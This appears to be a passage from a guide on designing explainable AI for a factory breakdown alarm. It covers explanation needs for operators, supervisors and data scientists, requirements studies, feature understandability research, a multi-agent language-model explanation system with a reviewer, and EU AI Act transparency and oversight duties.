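|---|---|---|
| How does it work overall? | Rules, a small tree, or overall feature importance | It sounds only when both readings are high |
| Why this result? | Feature attribution or similar cases | Both readings are high, as they were in March |
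| Why not another result? | Comparison with the expected result | It stayed silent at 0.40 because the temperature was normal |
| What would give a different result? | Counterfactual | Either reading at normal |
| What would leave the result the same? | Rules or safe ranges | With normal vibration, it stays silent at any temperature |
| What if this input changed? | What-if exploration | If the thermometer is right and the machine is cool, the risk is 0.40 |
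| How well does it perform? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limits | It is often wrong after a cold start |
| What data did it learn from? | A description of the training data | Readings from a hall that is usually hot |
| What does the output mean? | Documentation | 0.75 is the risk of a breakdown, not the amount of wear |

One of the hospital questions shows how the matching can go wrong. A participant asked what change to a patient's care might lower the risk. Liao and colleagues classified this as a request for a different result, for which their guide suggests counterfactuals. But the participant wanted to lower the patient's actual risk, not just the model's prediction. The operator who asks whether cooling will save the bearing is asking the same kind of question. Designers should put such questions in a separate group, since no explanation of the model can answer them. The guide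 covers only questions about the model, and Liao and colleagues describe it as a suggestion that teams should adapt.

The hospital project shows that the procedure can be carried out. It had no comparison team using another approach, so it can't show that starting from questions leads to better explanations.

### Turning questions into requirements

Someone then has to write the answers down as requirements that a developer can build and a tester can check. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explanation requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a truck safety feature. (RE stands for requirements engineering, the work of finding out and recording what a system must do.) The practitioners thought aloud as they worked, using three established techniques at each of three stages.

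| Stage | Techniques | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people need | Interviews, brainstorming, task analysis | People meant different things by "explanation"; discussion drifted to safety and performance; it was hard to say where in the work an explanation belonged |
| Writing it down | Structured sentences, use-case diagrams, graphs of competing goals | The sentences were hard to test; the diagrams left things out; the graphs showed trade-offs but were complicated |
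| Checking the result | User feedback, walkthroughs, legal compliance checks | People discussed the wording instead of whether the explanation helped; the legal terms were unclear and no lawyer took part |

Because the group never agreed on what an explanation was for, its requirements were vague, and nobody could tell later whether the system met them. Habiba and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Only two or three people tried each technique, too few to rank the techniques, and the participants were engineers and researchers rather than truck drivers. The study does show that experienced engineers can struggle with this task even when they know the product well.

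A requirement such as "The alarm must give a clear explanation" causes trouble because it is too vague to test. A better one would name the user, the task, the time limit and the pass mark: "In a simulator, operators choose the right part to inspect within 30 seconds in at least 18 of 20 alarms." The 20 alarms should include some false ones, since an explanation can lead people to follow a wrong prediction. Another group of operators should do the same test without the explanation, because experienced people might pass anyway.

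The other two requirements need different tests. Data scientists could look for faults that a colleague has planted in the model. Supervisors could review three months of alarms and decide whether to change the alarm threshold. The testers could then check each decision against what happened to the machines.

### One record for everyone

All three people can work from a single record of each prediction. For tonight's alarm, it would contain:

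- the machine, the time, both readings and the last check of each sensor;
- the model version, the risk of 0.75 and its uncertainty range;
- the attribution and the baseline it starts from;
- the most similar past case, with what the mechanic found;
- the explanation each person saw;
- any later inspection, correction or report.

The factory has to save a record for quiet nights too, or the data scientist will have nothing to examine after a silent breakdown.

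| | Operator | Supervisor | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | "Vibration and temperature are both high, as they were before the worn bearing in March"; where to look first; a warning after a cold start | The same message; both readings since the shift began; nearby machines; the quarter's false alarms and missed breakdowns | The same message; the risk and its range; shares of 0.375 and 0.275 with their baseline; model version; sensor history; accuracy on each slice |
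| Can change | A reading, if a handheld instrument disagrees with the sensor | Who responds and how quickly; the alarm threshold, within tested limits | The training data, the features and the model, after tests on fresh cases |
| Can report | What the inspection found; a wrong reason; a missing circumstance; "not sure" | The cost of a stoppage; a pattern across machines or shifts | Known weak spots; what happened to each earlier report |

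When the operator corrects the temperature reading and the risk falls to 0.40, the system should save this result beside the original 0.75. The data scientist can then see that a bad sensor caused the alarm, and a technician can replace the sensor.

The supervisor's control over the threshold needs limits because the effects of changing it are easy to underestimate. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.35 would make the alarm sound for a shaking machine at normal temperature, which would have caught the breakdown that happened without an alarm. But if the predicted risk of 0.40 is accurate, six out of ten of these extra alarms would be false. The supervisor can judge how much production the false alarms would disrupt, and the data scientist can estimate how often they would occur.

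Showing everyone the same opening message addresses the concern at REHAU that personalised explanations would make it hard for a team leader to help an operator. When the operator calls, both see the same sentence about the same machine. The system should show the rest to anyone who requests it, since an operator who suspects a fault after cold starts may want the data scientist's accuracy figures. Job title should determine only which view opens first and who may change the model.

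Some of the IBM designers told Liao and colleagues that explanations could put people off a useful product by exposing rare failures, or reasons that individual users thought were wrong. Product teams have a commercial interest in avoiding this, but in a factory it seems a poor reason to hide a weakness that operators can act on, such as cold starts.

The records are also useful before anyone relies on the alarm. In the EXPLAIN Project's proposed life cycle, domain specialists see explanations while the model is still in training, then review its reasoning for misleading patterns before it goes into use. A process engineer reviewing a hundred records at that stage might notice that the night shift was raising the predicted risk, before an operator had to report it.

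### Features people recognise

A shared sentence about the alarm works only if everyone understands the features it mentions. Most people in a factory understand "vibration at the motor bearing", but they may not understand a sensor code or a statistical summary of the signal. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for measuring this understanding before anyone trains a model. People rate statements from 1 to 5, such as that they know what a feature measures and can easily tell if a value is high or low. The questionnaire has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones.

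The researchers tested a longer draft on 1,440 people, who rated features used in hiring, medicine and lending. Their answers separated into two parts. One is about whether people understand the feature and how it was measured. The other is about whether they think it is important for the prediction, should be used and is fair.

A factory should keep the two scores separate. Operators understand what the night shift is, so they might give it 5 on all six statements about understanding. If they think it has nothing to do with bearing wear, they might give it 1 on the other three. The average is 33 ÷ 9, or about 3.7, and a half-understood feature might get the same. Averaging would hide the low second score, which is a warning of a possible spurious correlation.

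The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, which can differ from how well they actually understand it. It also applies only to data in tables, so it would suit "average vibration in the past minute" but not the raw vibration trace. The raters were members of the public in English-speaking countries, so a factory would need ratings from its own staff.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, then used the scores to choose a model's inputs. They worked with two data sets, one on customers who might leave a phone company and one on medical signs of smoking. For each, they found the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. A second model used the five most informative features, whether or not people understood them.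 In the medical data, choosing features that people understood replaced a liver enzyme and a kidney measure with age and weight.

| | Phone company: understandable | Phone company: informative | Smoking: understandable | Smoking: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Times people preferred its explanation | 185 of 300 | 115 of 300 | 200 of 300 | 100 of 300 |

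Choosing understandable features barely reduced accuracy. People who saw both explanations side by side more often said they better understood the one that used these features, but when other participants rated the explanations one at a time, the scores hardly differed. The benefit is probably real but small, and nobody tested whether participants understood either version.

Cutting the number of features to five may have reduced accuracy more than choosing familiar ones did. A model with all 24 medical features had a balanced accuracy of 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for both short lists. The models had different settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but a factory should check how much accuracy it would lose before removing sensors to shorten an explanation. It can often keep a sensor in the model and show it further down the screen.

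Choosing the features before training also keeps the explanation faithful to the model. Rossberg and colleagues point out that an explanation would be less authentic if the model used less understandable features but the explanation left them out.

### Letting a language model do the rewriting

A language model can turn one record into a short message for an operator and a longer one for a data scientist, but it can also misstate the record. *Who Are You Explaining To?* describes XstrAI, a system from August 2026 that tries to prevent such errors by dividing the work among three language-model agents. All three receive the same fixed card, which contains the prediction, the feature values, the SHAP attributions and limits on what the text may claim.

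1. The Framer plans the explanation for one audience, including the order of the features, the tone and any cautions.
2. The Narrator writes the text from the card and the plan.
3. The Reviewer compares the text with the card. It looks for invented facts, reversed attributions, claims about causes, medical advice and unsuitable language.

If the Reviewer rejects a text, the Framer or Narrator tries again, up to twice. In one stroke case, the first version for patients listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the predicted risk. The Reviewer caught the mistake and sent the text back.

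The researchers tested XstrAI on 208 diabetes and stroke cases, with versions for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Three other language models ranked its texts against those from 11 simpler setups. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind two models given a single prompt that described the reader. A data scientist who wants every number and direction apparently gains little from the extra agents, and in a factory could just open the record. The ranking for clinicians is shaky because the three judging models often ranked the texts differently.

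The most worrying result concerns the texts for patients. The researchers used another language model to extract each feature's direction from these texts and compare it with the card.

| Text | Directions that matched the card |
|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 100% |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 100% |
| XstrAI, for patients | 70% |
| One prompt, for patients | 99% |

Some of the other 30% of directions may have been missing or too vague to extract, rather than wrong. But the judges preferred XstrAI's patient texts to the single-prompt versions that stated the directions more reliably. Judges can therefore prefer a pleasant text even when it gives the reader less information about the model.

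In the patient versions, the researchers also deliberately moved features that a person can change, such as body mass index, up the list and features such as age down. The equivalent for an operator would be to list temperature above vibration because a fan can lower the temperature, but that would suggest a remedy that might not work.

Five clinicians, five patients and five data scientists rated the texts written for their group. The clinicians rated understandability at 4.7 out of 5 on average, the patients at 4.2 and the data scientists at 3.9. The patients rated trust at only 3.0. Nobody tested what the readers had understood or showed them a different version for comparison, and none of the readers was an operator or supervisor. The texts were around 150 to 230 words long, far longer than the two or three sentences that former operators at REHAU recommended.

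### Finding omissions and invented reasons

Because the record is fixed, a program can check much of a text against it. Four rules would cover the most likely errors in an alarm message:

- Every reason must appear in the record. "The lubricant has run low" fails because the record contains nothing about lubricant.
- Every large contribution must appear in the text. "Vibration is high" fails because it leaves out temperature, which contributed 0.275.
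- Each direction must match. A normal temperature that lowered the risk can't appear among the reasons for an alarm.
- Claims about causes and instructions to act need a source other than the attribution, such as a mechanic's report.

The second rule is easy to forget because every statement in an incomplete message may be true. Designers have to decide how large a contribution can be before the message must mention it.

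A simple word search will miss some errors and reject some sound texts, especially when the language is informal. In the XstrAI tests, such a search matched 38% of the directions in the patient texts, while the language model matched 70%. But a language model that checks another can also make mistakes. XstrAI uses a model from one family to write and a model from another to review, so that the reviewer is less likely to favour text resembling its own.

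The factory can measure how accurate its checker is by planting errors in correct messages. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages contain an invented reason, and the checker catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones. Two bad messages will still reach operators, and 49 good ones will go back for rewriting. That may be acceptable for a system that sends one message per alarm, if the operator can open the record to check the message.

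No check against the record can catch an error in the record itself, such as a reading from a jammed sensor.

Explaining an alarm based on two features probably doesn't require a language model. Rossberg and colleagues generated their explanations from a template that states the prediction, lists the features that support it, and then adds any that count against it. Explanations built this way can't contain invented reasons, and dull wording does no harm in an alarm. A language model would be more useful for answering follow-up questions or summarising ten years of repair notes, where no template could cover every case.

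### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some explanation for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and how people can oversee it.

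The EXPLAIN Project quotes an earlier wording of Article 13 that refers to "users", which could suggest that every operator is entitled to an explanation. The adopted law refers to deployers, so in this example the duty is towards the factory.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate, understand what it can and can't do, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who has to call the shift leader before stopping the line may therefore lack the authority to be the overseer, however good the on-screen explanation is.

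Neither article requires SHAP, counterfactuals or any other particular method. A plain statement of where the alarm fails, a stop button and someone trained to use it could do more to satisfy the articles than a detailed attribution.

Whether these duties apply to a factory alarm depends on what the alarm does. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products can be high-risk, while an alarm that only helps to schedule repairs probably isn't. That text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's current official text is a more reliable source for the dates and the classification than guides, many of which still give the 2024 version.

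### Comparing the three views

A factory buying or building such a system can record what the system explains using the scoresheet in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). The sheet covers access to the code, data and developers; how reliable the explanations are; what people can learn about the system as a whole; and which questions the system can answer about a single result. It doesn't sort the answers by audience, because its creators think the boundaries between groups are unclear. But they recommend identifying the users and their goals before filling it in, so a factory can complete one sheet for each view.

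| Item on the scoresheet | Operator | Supervisor | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | One-sentence rule | One-sentence rule | Full formula and training data |
| How well it works | Warning after a cold start | False alarms and missed breakdowns | Accuracy on every slice |
| Questions about a past result | Why? | Why? Why not? | Why? Why not? Why this rather than that? |
| Hypothetical questions | What if this sensor is wrong? | What if the threshold changes? | All types |
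| Reliability of explanations | High with a template | High with a template | High |

If a language model writes the messages, the factory has to reconsider the last row for the operator and supervisor, because the model's sentences are only as reliable as the checks on them. The numbers in the record remain as reliable as before.

An older scale, part of the IEEE P7001 standard on transparency, does rank explanations by audience. For end users, Winikoff and colleagues summarise it as six levels:

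- 0: no transparency;
- 1: general information about how the system works;
- 2: the same information in interactive form;
- 3: answers to "why?" about particular cases;
- 4: answers to "what if?";
- 5: continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

A higher level isn't always better. Unrestricted what-if exploration would raise the operator's view from level 3 to level 4, but it can mislead, so the view in the table allows what-if exploration only for checking a suspect sensor.

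The scoresheet has a similar weakness, since it records which explanations exist rather than whether they help. When its three creators applied it to ChatGPT as a travel adviser, the chatbot answered many types of question, but they found no information on whether its stated reasons were the real ones. A service robot had reliable records of its decisions, but its developers had to turn them into explanations by hand. So far only these three researchers have used the sheet, on six systems. A factory that receives a completed sheet from a seller should ask the seller to demonstrate each item on a recorded alarm, with the factory's own operators at the screen.
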